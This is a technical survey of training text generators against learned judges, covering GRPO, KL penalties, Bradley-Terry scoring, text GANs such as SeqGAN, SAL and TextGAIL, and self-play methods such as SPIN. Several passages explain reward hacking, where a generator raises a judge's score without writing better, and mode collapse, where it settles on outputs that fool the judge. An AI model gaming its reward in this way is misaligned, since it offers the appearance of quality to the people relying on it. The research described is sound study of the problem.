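# Training a text generator against a learned judge: methods, instability, loss of variety and reward hacking

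## Learned judges, adversarial training and self-play in brief

Training a text generator against a learned judge is a way to improve a language model at writing that can't be checked against a correct answer. One model, the generator, writes stories, poems or other open-ended text. A second model, the judge, compares texts, and the generator receives a reward when the judge favours its text. Researchers either keep the judge's weights fixed while the generator trains (a frozen judge) or keep training the judge on the generator's latest output (a co-trained judge). The method derives from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces artificial data while another learns to distinguish it from real data, and from self-play, where programs learned chess and Go by playing against themselves.

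### Two openings and no answer key

Take the prompt "A woman returns a library book forty years late" and two openings for the story:

> A. The fine came to fourteen hundred and sixty-one dollars, and Ruth had brought it in dimes.
>
> B. By the time my mother took the book back, the library was a dentist's office.

A program can check the spelling, count the words and confirm the arithmetic in opening A, where ten cents a day over forty years comes to 1,461 dollars. Both openings pass, but these checks don't measure which story a reader would rather continue, and two readers may well disagree about that.

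Rewards can be more reliable in mathematics and programming, where rules can check the output. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used rule-based rewards on such tasks, matching its final answers or running its code. They added learned preference scores only later, when they extended training to other kinds of request.

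For fiction, the only standard is readers' preference. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and used readers' upvotes to decide which was better. When they read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. Some losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but these flaws did not generally distinguish losers from winners. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) goes further and excludes errors from its 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese creative writing. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of them, both texts in a pair are grammatical, factually accurate and matched in length, and at least two of three annotators agree on the better one. Readers evidently still have preferences when neither text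 has mistakes. But the agreement rule drops pairs that split the annotators, so the remaining pairs are probably easier to judge than an average pair of competent stories.

### The generator as a policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, write for a text $y$ and a condition $x$, such as a prompt, in the form

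$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model writes a story by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same prompt yields a different story on each run.

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Training raises the probability of actions that led to a high numerical reward. For language models, the reward usually arrives only at the last token, so if a judge gives a thousand-word story 0.7, the score doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it.

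A raw reward is also hard to read without a baseline, because 0.7 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. The advantage is the reward measured against such a baseline. Older methods trained a further network, often about as large as the generator, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. For each prompt the generator writes a group of $G$ texts, the judge scores them all, and the advantage of text $i$ is

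$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the judge scores four drafts 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token of the best draft, including those in its weaker sentences, receives +1.41 and becomes more likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift any token's probability.

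Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 the same advantages as the scores above, so the generator learns as much from a faint preference as from a strong one. If all four drafts receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. *OR Else* (2026) includes the small constant that programmers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

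Most runs add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the generator moves away from a fixed starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The generator then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the generator's own texts, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The standard reason for the penalty is that a generator can push a judge's score up without writing better. Earlier methods subtracted the penalty from the reward token by token. GRPO places it directly in the training loss, *Part I* (2025) notes, and so leaves the advantages alone.

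The best policy under this objective has a known form, which Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use in their derivation:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A smaller coefficient $\beta$ lets the judge's scores change the generator more. If one text scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the odds of generating it rather than the other by about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A text that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero. The penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so it limits real improvements as much as changes that exploit the judge.

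### From verdicts to scores

A judge can compare two texts in two ways. One is to read both and name the better one. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), the judge is a language model that sees two stories labeled A and B and then completes the sentence "The more creative response is Response". The wording matters a lot. A pilot run checked whether judges prefer an intact story to the same words in random order. The check failed with "creative" but worked with "better".

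The other way is to give each text a score of its own and derive the verdict from the scores. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the judge gives the dentist opening 2.3 and the dimes opening 1.3, the difference is 1 and the dentist opening should win about 73% of comparisons. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Scores of 102.3 and 101.3 would also give about 73%, because only the difference between the scores affects the probability.

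To train such a judge, researchers show it pairs of texts with a known winner and minimise $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$. The loss is 0.31 when the judge scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 when it scores the winner one point below. This method gives each text a single score, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by a larger margin. The model therefore cannot represent circular preferences or readers who divide into camps.

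Fein and colleagues found little difference between judges that pick from a pair and judges that score each text. Both kinds agreed with Reddit's voters on about 78% of pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model they tried without special training. When the judge that compares pairs wrote out its reasons first, its agreement fell to 72%. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *StoryAlign*, in which the judge must find the preferred story among four and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best existing model chose correctly 66.3% of the time, and a judge they trained on about 100,000 story pairs reached 75.0%. Both results concern short fiction. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a stricter standard than upvotes. It tests a judge meant for use as a training reward against professional screenwriters' verdicts on 500 story pairs. A judge with 78% agreement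 still contradicts Reddit's voters on more than one pair in five, and a generator trained against it is rewarded in those cases too.

### Generative adversarial networks

The idea of training the writer and the judge together comes from work on images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared their generator to counterfeiters and their judge, the discriminator, to the police. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real example or a product of the generator $G$ and outputs the probability that it is real. The two play for a single quantity:

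$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$G$ turns random noise $z$ into an output. The first term is high when $D$ classifies real examples as real, and the second is high when it classifies $G$'s outputs as fake. Training adjusts $D$'s weights to raise the sum and $G$'s weights to lower it. In practice, training alternates between the two, with one or more updates of $D$ for each update of $G$.

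For a fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the two terms in the denominator are equal and $D^*$ is one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only solution of the ideal game. The generator then reproduces the weak examples in the real data too, and the objective does not reward it for writing better than the reference texts.

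The proof assumes that each player can represent any function. Real players are neural networks with a finite set of weights, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the convergence results do not apply to them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the usual remedies improve training but still do not guarantee that it reaches the solution. An output of one half is therefore ambiguous in a real run, because a weak discriminator facing a mediocre generator would also produce it. A generator can also settle on a few outputs that fool the discriminator, which is called mode collapse.

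Text consists of discrete tokens, so the discriminator's gradient cannot flow back into the generator as it does through the pixels of an image. *Neural Text Generation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes the common workaround, which is to use the discriminator's score for a finished text as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Self-play and the missing rulebook

In self-play, the learner is its own opponent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random moves and knew only the rules. One network chose the moves for both sides, so AlphaZero always faced an opponent at its own level, even as it improved. The rules scored each final position as +1, 0 or −1, and the network learned to predict that result and to prefer the moves that a search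 had favoured. After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program.

Go resembles writing in that good play is hard to capture in hand-written rules. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that nobody found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn from game records or self-play. Unlike writing, though, Go has rules that determine the winner of a finished game regardless of what the players have learned, so a program cannot influence how the result is judged. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, needed no expert data beyond those rules.

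In a story contest, only the judge determines which story wins. If the judge overrates a certain kind of ending, stories with that ending win, and more training produces more of them (reward hacking). Self-play for language models has mostly been used on tasks with a checker. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, find that most methods for learning from little data deal with mathematics or code, and they list creative writing among the tasks for future work.

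### What the judge compares

Researchers have set up the contest between texts in three ways, which differ in what the generator's new text has to beat.

The generated text may have to beat a reference text written by a human or a stronger model. Cai and colleagues did this with poems, among other tasks. Their judge earns a point for finding the expert's text in a pair, the generator earns one if the judge picks the generated text instead, and either may receive part of a point for a tie. Apart from ties, one gains only when the other loses, as in a generative adversarial network. The researcher already knows the correct label for each pair, because they know where each text came from. But the label only records origin, so the judge can learn to tell the texts apart by features that no reader cares about.

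Comparing a generated story with a human one does not by itself make a judge the generator's opponent. A frozen judge that has learned readers' preferences can make the same comparison, but it isn't rewarded when the generated story loses. It may even favor the generated story, since Xia and colleagues found that existing judges tended to prefer stories by language models to stories by people.

New output may instead have to beat the generator's own earlier output, with the judge deciding which is better. AlphaGo Zero was trained this way, with the rules of Go deciding each game, and a new player replaced the best earlier one only if it won more than 55% of their games. A later story can be worse than an earlier one, so the newer text can't automatically be labelled the winner. The verdict has to come from human readers, a stronger model or a judge that has learned from them.

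Finally, two current samples for the same prompt can compete with each other, with the judge again as referee. Yu and colleagues mention OAIF, in which a language model labels pairs of the generator's current responses, and SPPO, which treats training as a two-player constant-sum game. The generator supplies both texts, so one of its samples wins whenever the other loses. Its average win rate therefore stays at 50% however much it improves or declines, and only a comparison with outside text can reveal the change.

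A judge that acts as a referee can keep training alongside the generator. In one version of GRPO, tested on mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* keeps training the judge on fresh samples from the generator, mixed with 10% of older data, so that its scores remain usable as the generator changes. Unlike an opponent, this judge is trained to score answers accurately and is not penalized when the generator produces a good one.

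## Text generators trained against discriminators, 2016 to 2021

Early text generators trained against a discriminator were small recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and summarize the text so far in a fixed-length list of numbers. Their main benchmarks were photo captions of about 11 words and news sentences of about 50 tokens or fewer. Most results from this period therefore concern single sentences, with a few exceptions such as four-line poems.

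Researchers normally trained text generators by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of each next word in human-written texts. During this training the generator always continues human text, but when it writes, it continues its own words, and an early mistake can lead to a context unlike anything in the training data. This mismatch, called exposure bias, was the usual argument for adding a judge, because a generator rewarded for finished samples trains on its own output.

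### Passing a score back to the words

A judge's gradient shows how to adjust an output slightly so that it looks more real. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains that such small adjustments make little sense for words. A pixel can become one percent brighter, but no word is one percent of the way from "dog" to "horse". Sampling adds another problem, because a tiny change in the generator's probabilities usually leaves the sampled sentence unchanged. The judge's score then stays the same too, so it provides no gradient for training the generator.

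SeqGAN avoids the problem by using the score only as a reward. The reward is the judge's probability that the finished sentence is real, and training moves the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} Q(y_{<t}, y_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

The gradient passes through the generator's log-probabilities, which are smooth, and not through the judge. $Q$ is the value of choosing the word $y_t$ given the preceding words.

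The judge can score only complete sentences, so SeqGAN estimates $Q$ with Monte Carlo completions. After word $t$, the generator finishes the sentence $N$ times at random, and $Q$ is the average of the judge's scores:

$$Q(y_{<t}, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}\big), \qquad Y^{(n)} \text{ begins with } y_1, \dots, y_t$$

For the last word, $Q$ is the score of the sentence itself. Suppose the generator has written "A man riding a" and picks "horse" as the next word. If the judge scores four completions at 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, then $Q$ for "horse" is their average, 0.5. If the completions after "sink" average 0.1, "horse" has five times the weight in the update. Each word gets its own credit, but this takes a lot of computation. With 16 completions per word, the judge has to score 305 texts for one 20-word sentence.

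Training starts by pretraining both models, the generator with maximum likelihood. The two are then updated alternately, and the judge is trained on equal numbers of generated and real sentences. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times between updates of the judge, the generator improved quickly at first, but the judge fell behind and its scores became misleading. Pretraining also proved necessary in *ReGAN* (Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues, 2018), which trained a similar system on toy sequences such as "x+x*x". Without any pretraining, the system could not learn even the sequences' only rule, that the letter alternates with an operator.

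To measure quality exactly, Yu and colleagues used a fixed random network (the oracle) as the source of "real" 20-token sequences and computed how probable it made the generator's output. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 8.74 for SeqGAN, 9.04 for maximum likelihood and 10.31 for random tokens. In a second, small test, they showed 70 experts 60 Chinese quatrains, 20 each from human poets, SeqGAN and a generator trained by maximum likelihood. The experts judged 60% of the human poems to be human work, compared with 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the maximum-likelihood generator's. Neither test measured variety, so a generator that repeated one excellent output would have passed both.

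### Vanishing rewards and repeated patterns

Lu and colleagues, three of whom were among SeqGAN's four authors, reported two failures in their survey. One occurs when the judge becomes much stronger than the generator, so that every generated sentence scores almost zero. In their example, three clumsy sentences score $10^{-10}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-20}$. The ranking is sensible, but rewards this small barely change the generator. Scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would give the same ranking and a usable training signal.

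SeqGAN's successors therefore changed the conversion of scores into rewards. MaliGAN (2017) uses $D/(1-D)$ instead of $D$. For the ideal discriminator $D^*$, this ratio equals $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, so a sentence earns more if people write it more often than the generator does. Averaged over the generator's samples, the update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_g}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_g}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_g\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_g\right]$$

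The right-hand side is the maximum likelihood update, so with an ideal judge MaliGAN would reduce to the method it was supposed to improve on. The ratio $D/(1-D)$ is almost equal to $D$ near zero, so using it barely changes the reward for very weak samples. For those, MaliGAN relies on a second step, which rescales the rewards by their running mean and variance.

RankGAN (2017) replaces the real-or-fake classification with a ranking. Its judge measures how similar a generated sentence and a set of human sentences each are to a human reference sentence, then rewards the generated sentence according to its share of the total similarity. RankGAN often trained better than SeqGAN, but it requires extra human sentences at every step.

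LeakGAN (2017) shows the generator the judge's internal features while it writes, and bases rewards on rank alone. In a batch of $B$ samples, the sample at position $i$ from the top receives

$$R_i = \sigma\big(\delta\,(0.5 - i/B)\big)$$

where $\delta$ sets the spread. With three samples and $\delta = 6$, the rewards are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05, whether the judge's scores were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 or the minute numbers above. The rule keeps the signal alive, but it also rewards the best of three equally bad sentences.

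The other failure is mode collapse. Policy gradients raise the probability of words that scored well. The generator then samples those words more often, and each new success raises their probability again. SeqGAN drifted towards short sentences, which are easier to get right. According to Lu and colleagues, LeakGAN did better on long sentences but collapsed in other ways. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the official code for such systems was prone to extreme mode collapse, which made the published results hard to reproduce.

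### Self-Adversarial Learning

Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, tried to solve both problems with a method called SAL, which rewards the generator when a learned judge rates a new sentence above one of the generator's earlier sentences. This is the closest precedent from the period for a contest in which a learned judge compares a generator's texts with each other. The generator was tiny, a single recurrent layer with a state of 32 numbers.

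SAL's judge takes two sentences and outputs the probabilities that the first is better than, worse than or indistinguishable from the second. For training, a human sentence is labelled better than a generated one, and two sentences of the same origin are labelled indistinguishable. With 10,000 human and 10,000 generated captions, this rule yields about 200 million pairs.

If the judge learned only from these pairs, it would rate any two generated sentences as tied, and the generator would receive no reward. Zhou and colleagues therefore added pairs from the maximum likelihood phase, labeling a sentence generated late in that phase as better than one from its first epochs. In SAL, "better" means closer to human text or to the output of a more fully trained generator, and the judge is trained without human ratings of which sentence is better.

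For a new sentence $x_g$ and an earlier one $x_r$, the reward weights the three probabilities:

$$r(x_g, x_r) = w_{>}\,D_{>}(x_g, x_r) + w_{<}\,D_{<}(x_g, x_r) + w_{\approx}\,D_{\approx}(x_g, x_r)$$

At the start of training, $w_{>}$ is 1, $w_{<}$ is −0.1 and $w_{\approx}$ is 0. During training, $w_{>}$ falls steadily to 0.8 and $w_{<}$ to −0.2, a schedule intended to encourage exploration early and caution later. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.3 to "better", 0.5 to "worse" and 0.2 to "indistinguishable", the sentence's reward is 0.25 at the start and 0.14 at the end. Even at the end, the reward is negative only if "worse" is more than four times as probable as "better".

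The earlier sentences come from a memory of samples from the last several training steps. Comparing only with the latest samples made training less stable because the new and old sentences were too closely related. In each round, the judge trains on pairs from the memory and the human texts. The generator trains against sentences from the memory, and its new output is added to the memory. SAL completes unfinished sentences at random, as SeqGAN does.

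Two captions from the paper show the intended effect. "A man holding a suitcase holding a phones", from early in training, received 0.018 from SeqGAN's judge. SAL's judge gave it 0.051 against a human caption, but 0.561 against an equally poor caption by the generator. The much better "a woman sitting on a bench on a park", from late in training, received 0.825 from SeqGAN's judge but only 0.086 in SAL, because it was hardly better than the generator's other captions. The generator therefore gains little by repeating such a sentence. However, SAL doesn't reward variety itself, so an unusual sentence of the same quality would receive just as little.

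Zhou and colleagues trained each system five times on captions from the COCO image collection and on news sentences, and 20 graduate students rated samples from 1 to 5. The table gives averages. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the output, so lower is better. Forward BLEU-2 is the share of word pairs in the output that also occur in real text. Backward BLEU-2 is the share of word pairs in real text that also occur in the output, so it measures diversity.

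| | Maximum likelihood | SeqGAN | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions: perplexity | 338 | 307 | 231 |
| Captions: forward BLEU-2 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.785 |
| Captions: backward BLEU-2 | 0.759 | 0.694 | 0.724 |
| Captions: students' rating | 2.96 | 3.26 | 3.84 |
| News: perplexity | 703 | 744 | 613 |
| News: backward BLEU-2 | 0.741 | 0.693 | 0.726 |
| News: students' rating | 2.35 | 2.19 | 2.65 |

SAL's sentences were clearly better than the others, and it lost less variety than SeqGAN. It still covered less of the real text than maximum likelihood did. The gap in backward BLEU-2 on captions is under two standard deviations, but the same pattern appears for three- to five-word sequences, and the generator's loss on real captions rose from 0.72 to 0.87.

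Removing the "indistinguishable" verdict, which allowed a tie, hurt SAL the most, raising perplexity from 231 to 292. Perplexity rose to 277 when new captions competed with human captions instead of the generator's own earlier ones, to 255 without the memory, and to 248 with fixed weights.

### Comparing quality at equal variety

Fluent but less varied output is also available without a judge, by lowering the sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score $o_i$ and chooses word $i$ with probability

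$$p_i \propto \exp(o_i / \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature. If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. The model then takes fewer risks. At temperature 0 it always takes the likeliest word, and the news model of Caccia and colleagues wrote the same sentence about a company's shares every time.

Earlier comparisons had sampled from maximum likelihood models at temperature 1, where the text is varied but poor word choices reduce its quality most. Caccia and colleagues instead varied the temperature of each system and compared quality at equal diversity. On the oracle test that had favoured SeqGAN, where lower scores are better, published scores were 8.74 for SeqGAN, 8.25 for RankGAN and 7.04 for LeakGAN. Maximum likelihood scored 9.40 at temperature 1 but 5.50 at 0.4. It reached 4.58 at 0.001 by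 repeating a single sequence, which shows that quality scores alone are not enough to compare systems. At every level of diversity, maximum likelihood produced better text than all the systems trained by reinforcement learning.

The result was the same for news sentences. At temperature 0.8, the maximum likelihood model scored 0.32 on BLEU-5 and LeakGAN scored 0.27. The maximum likelihood model also had a lower Self-BLEU-5, which measures how much a system's sentences resemble one another, at 0.41 against 0.51. Zhou and colleagues later found that the standard Self-BLEU program compared new samples with outdated ones, so those diversity figures may be unreliable. The finding does not depend on them, because Caccia and colleagues got the same ranking when they trained a new language model on each system's output and tested it on real text.

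To test adversarial training fairly, the researchers also built their own version with the best ideas from several papers and tried 300 configurations, six times as many as for maximum likelihood. The best configurations had long pretraining and the smallest learning rates, so adversarial training changed those models little. The entropy of the output, a measure of its unpredictability, fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

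Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, reached a similar result without varying the temperature. They tuned each system on 600,000 short English sentences with up to 100 trials, then retrained the best configuration seven times. No adversarial system was convincingly better than an ordinary language model. Their main measure was a distance between the distributions of real and generated sentences. The best learning rate after pretraining, by that measure, was the lowest one, which amounts to skipping adversarial training. LeakGAN's distinctive idea, giving the generator access to the judge's internal state, did not improve results.

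BLEU could mislead badly about the quality of generated text. One adversarial system scored 0.197, close to a language model's 0.204, but human raters gave the adversarial system 1.4 out of 5 for grammar and sense and the language model 3.37. The adversarial system produced sentences like "the children is at a red man man white whiteing".

Later tests mostly agreed. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) found that maximum likelihood did best on its combined measures of quality and diversity. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) came closest to an exception. Its generator did slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure of overall similarity to real text, but another measure suggested that maximum likelihood produced more varied samples.

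SAL's results are open to the same objection, because Zhou and colleagues compared each system at a single setting. Their best evidence is the sum of quality and diversity losses on the oracle test, which was 14.29 for SAL and 15.02 for maximum likelihood. SAL's quality loss alone was 7.71, much worse than the 5.50 that maximum likelihood reached at a low temperature. Part of SAL's gain may therefore come from narrowing its output, which lowering the temperature does without further training.

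### Pretrained models in TextGAIL

In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) suspected that earlier judges had learned too little to guide a generator. Their system, presented at a conference in 2021, initialized both the generator and the judge from models pretrained on large amounts of text. The generator was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the judge was RoBERTa with 125 million.

TextGAIL's judge compares a generated text with the human text for the same prompt and gives each a score. The generator's reward is the probability that its own text is the real one, $\sigma(s_{\text{generated}} - s_{\text{human}})$, the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. Two other changes keep training stable. Updates follow a clipping rule like GRPO's, and the training batches include human texts, 30% at first and fewer later, each with a fixed reward of 2, so the generator keeps imitating human writing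 while it learns from the judge.

The temperature test now gave a more favourable result. TextGAIL did better than a GPT-2 model trained on the same data by maximum likelihood at writing photo captions, building a sentence from three given words and ending a short story. The two models did not differ significantly on news sentences. Human raters confirmed the gain only for the two tasks with a prompt, building sentences and ending stories. They preferred TextGAIL's story endings in 60.5% of comparisons and the GPT-2 model's in 23.4%, and called the rest ties. For captions the figures were 31.2% and 27.6%, and for news 44.2% each. Wu and colleagues think that a prompt makes it easier for both the judge and human raters to tell a good text from a bad one. The story endings average only about 11 words, so the result is weak evidence about whole stories.

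Pretraining gave the judge useful knowledge. On a separate test that offered a sensible and a wrong ending for each story, the pretrained judge chose the sensible one 79.1% of the time without being trained for that task. A judge that started from random weights did so 51.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

SeqGAN's training still diverged when Wu and colleagues used large pretrained models in it. Its perplexity on the three-word task was 140, compared with 14.9 for TextGAIL. TextGAIL's perplexity rose to 111 without clipping and to 133 without human texts in the batches. Replacing the comparison with an ordinary real-or-fake judge raised it only to 17.3.

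### What later systems kept and dropped

Later systems kept the pretrained start and the clipping rule, and they now often use a KL penalty for the restraint that TextGAIL got from human texts. Relative rewards also remain in use. GRPO's advantages resemble LeakGAN's ranking within a batch, and both methods magnify differences that may be meaningless. Cai and colleagues' judge can declare a tie, as SAL's could. Some current systems also replay older samples to the judge.

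GRPO gives every token of a text the same credit, instead of using random completions to estimate credit for each token as SeqGAN did. Semeniuta and colleagues had already cast doubt on the value of these completions with tests in which a version of SeqGAN with one reward per sentence received a human rating of 3.49, while the version with completions received 2.78. The completions would also take an extremely large amount of compute for a thousand-word story.

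Researchers also stopped labelling text only by whether a human or a model wrote it. The judges in SeqGAN and TextGAIL learned only to recognise human text, and SAL added only labels based on the generator's progress during pretraining. A judge trained on readers' choices can score one human story above another, or a generated story above a human one.

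## Choosing what the judge learns from

Suppose the generator writes two drafts for the prompt about the overdue library book, one in which the woman pays her fine in dimes and another in which she finds a dentist's office where the library used to be. Both come from the same model, and nothing in the pair shows which should win. To train a judge on such pairs, researchers need a label source, which is whatever decides the correct verdict. Their choice affects the generator as well as the judge's accuracy, because the generator learns to write what the labels favour.

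Researchers have taken labels from the origin of each text, from readers' preferences, from flaws added on purpose and from the model's own verdicts.

### Reference texts against generated texts

The easiest label to assign is whether a text is a reference text or a generated one, because nobody has to read the text. A short derivation gives the formula for the ideal discriminator, which shows what a judge learns from such labels.

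For a given prompt, let $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that a reference text is $y$, and $p_{\text{gen}}(y)$ the probability that the generator writes $y$. (The distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$ has nothing to do with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting model in the KL penalty.) The judge sees equal numbers of both kinds of text and outputs $D$, its probability that $y$ is a reference text. The contribution of $y$ to the judge's objective is

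$$p_{\text{ref}}(y)\log D + p_{\text{gen}}(y)\log(1-D)$$

This is highest where its derivative with respect to $D$ is zero:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{D} - \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(y)}{1-D} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)+p_{\text{gen}}(y)}$$

Suppose 2% of the reference stories open with the weather, but only 0.5% of the generated ones do. Based on the opening alone, the ideal judge gives a story that opens with the weather a score of 0.02/0.025, or 0.8. An opening that is equally common in both sets scores 0.5, regardless of its quality.

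Putting $D^*$ back into the full objective shows where the game comes to rest:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\log D^*] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1-D^*)] = -\log 4 + 2\,D_{\text{JS}}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_{\text{gen}})$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The generator trains to lower this quantity, so its best possible result is to match the distribution of the reference texts exactly, the solution Goodfellow and colleagues identified. The judge then gives every text the same score, and the generator has nothing more to learn.

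A judge that compares the two texts in a pair has the same target. The odds that A rather than B is the reference text are $p_{\text{ref}}(A)\,p_{\text{gen}}(B)$ to $p_{\text{ref}}(B)\,p_{\text{gen}}(A)$, so the ideal Bradley-Terry score is

$$s^*(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{gen}}(y)}$$

The weather opening scores log 4, about 1.39. If the generator uses an opening twice as often as the reference authors do, that opening scores −0.69, however good it is.

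A judge trained on origin labels rewards the generator for imitating the reference texts rather than for writing well. If the generator has learned to write better endings than the reference authors, the ideal judge penalizes those endings because they are rare in the reference texts, and training pulls the generator back towards the authors' habits. Researchers can raise the standard only by choosing better reference texts, which leaves them with fewer texts to train on.

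### SPIN and DRIFT

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a self-play method on origin labels and called it SPIN. Its judge and its generator are successive versions of one language model. In each round, the current version $p_{\theta_t}$ answers a set of prompts that already have reference replies. A new version $p_\theta$, which starts as a copy of the current one, then learns to tell each reference reply $y$ from the old version's reply $y'$. The loss is the average of

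$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the usual loss for a Bradley-Terry judge, with $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_t})$ as the score. A reply has a positive score if the new version makes it more probable than the old version did. At the start of a round, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\lambda = 1$, if the new version makes the reference reply twice as likely and the old model's reply half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

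Under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy for a judge $f$ is proportional to $p_{\theta_t}\exp(f/\lambda)$. Solving for $f$ gives the score, $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_t})$, apart from a constant. A model that has learned to judge with this score is therefore already the improved generator, and it writes the losing replies for the next round. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss to train a generator on preferred and rejected texts without a separate judge. DPO normally needs someone to choose the preferred text, but in SPIN it is always the reference.

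Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how commuters in Southampton travel. The reference reply said that current data were unavailable and that buses had historically been the most popular choice. The model's reply gave exact percentages for cars and public transport. SPIN trains the model away from the second reply because the model wrote it, and would do so even if the percentages were correct.

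Chen and colleagues proved that SPIN's objective reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution matches that of the reference data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 50,000 prompts from its earlier training. Its average on a set of general benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Further ordinary training on the reference replies brought no gain or lowered the scores. The general benchmarks include arithmetic and factual questions, so these results are only indirect evidence about prose.

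A later variant, *DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu, 2026), compares only the parts where the reference and the model's text differ. It deletes the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "Anna will bring the cake on Friday" and the model writes "Anna will bring the wine on Sunday", only "cake Friday" and "wine Sunday" are compared. A second part of the loss rewards the model for giving each word of the reference a high probability somewhere in its output. In theory, training reaches equilibrium when the remaining parts of the texts have the same distribution.

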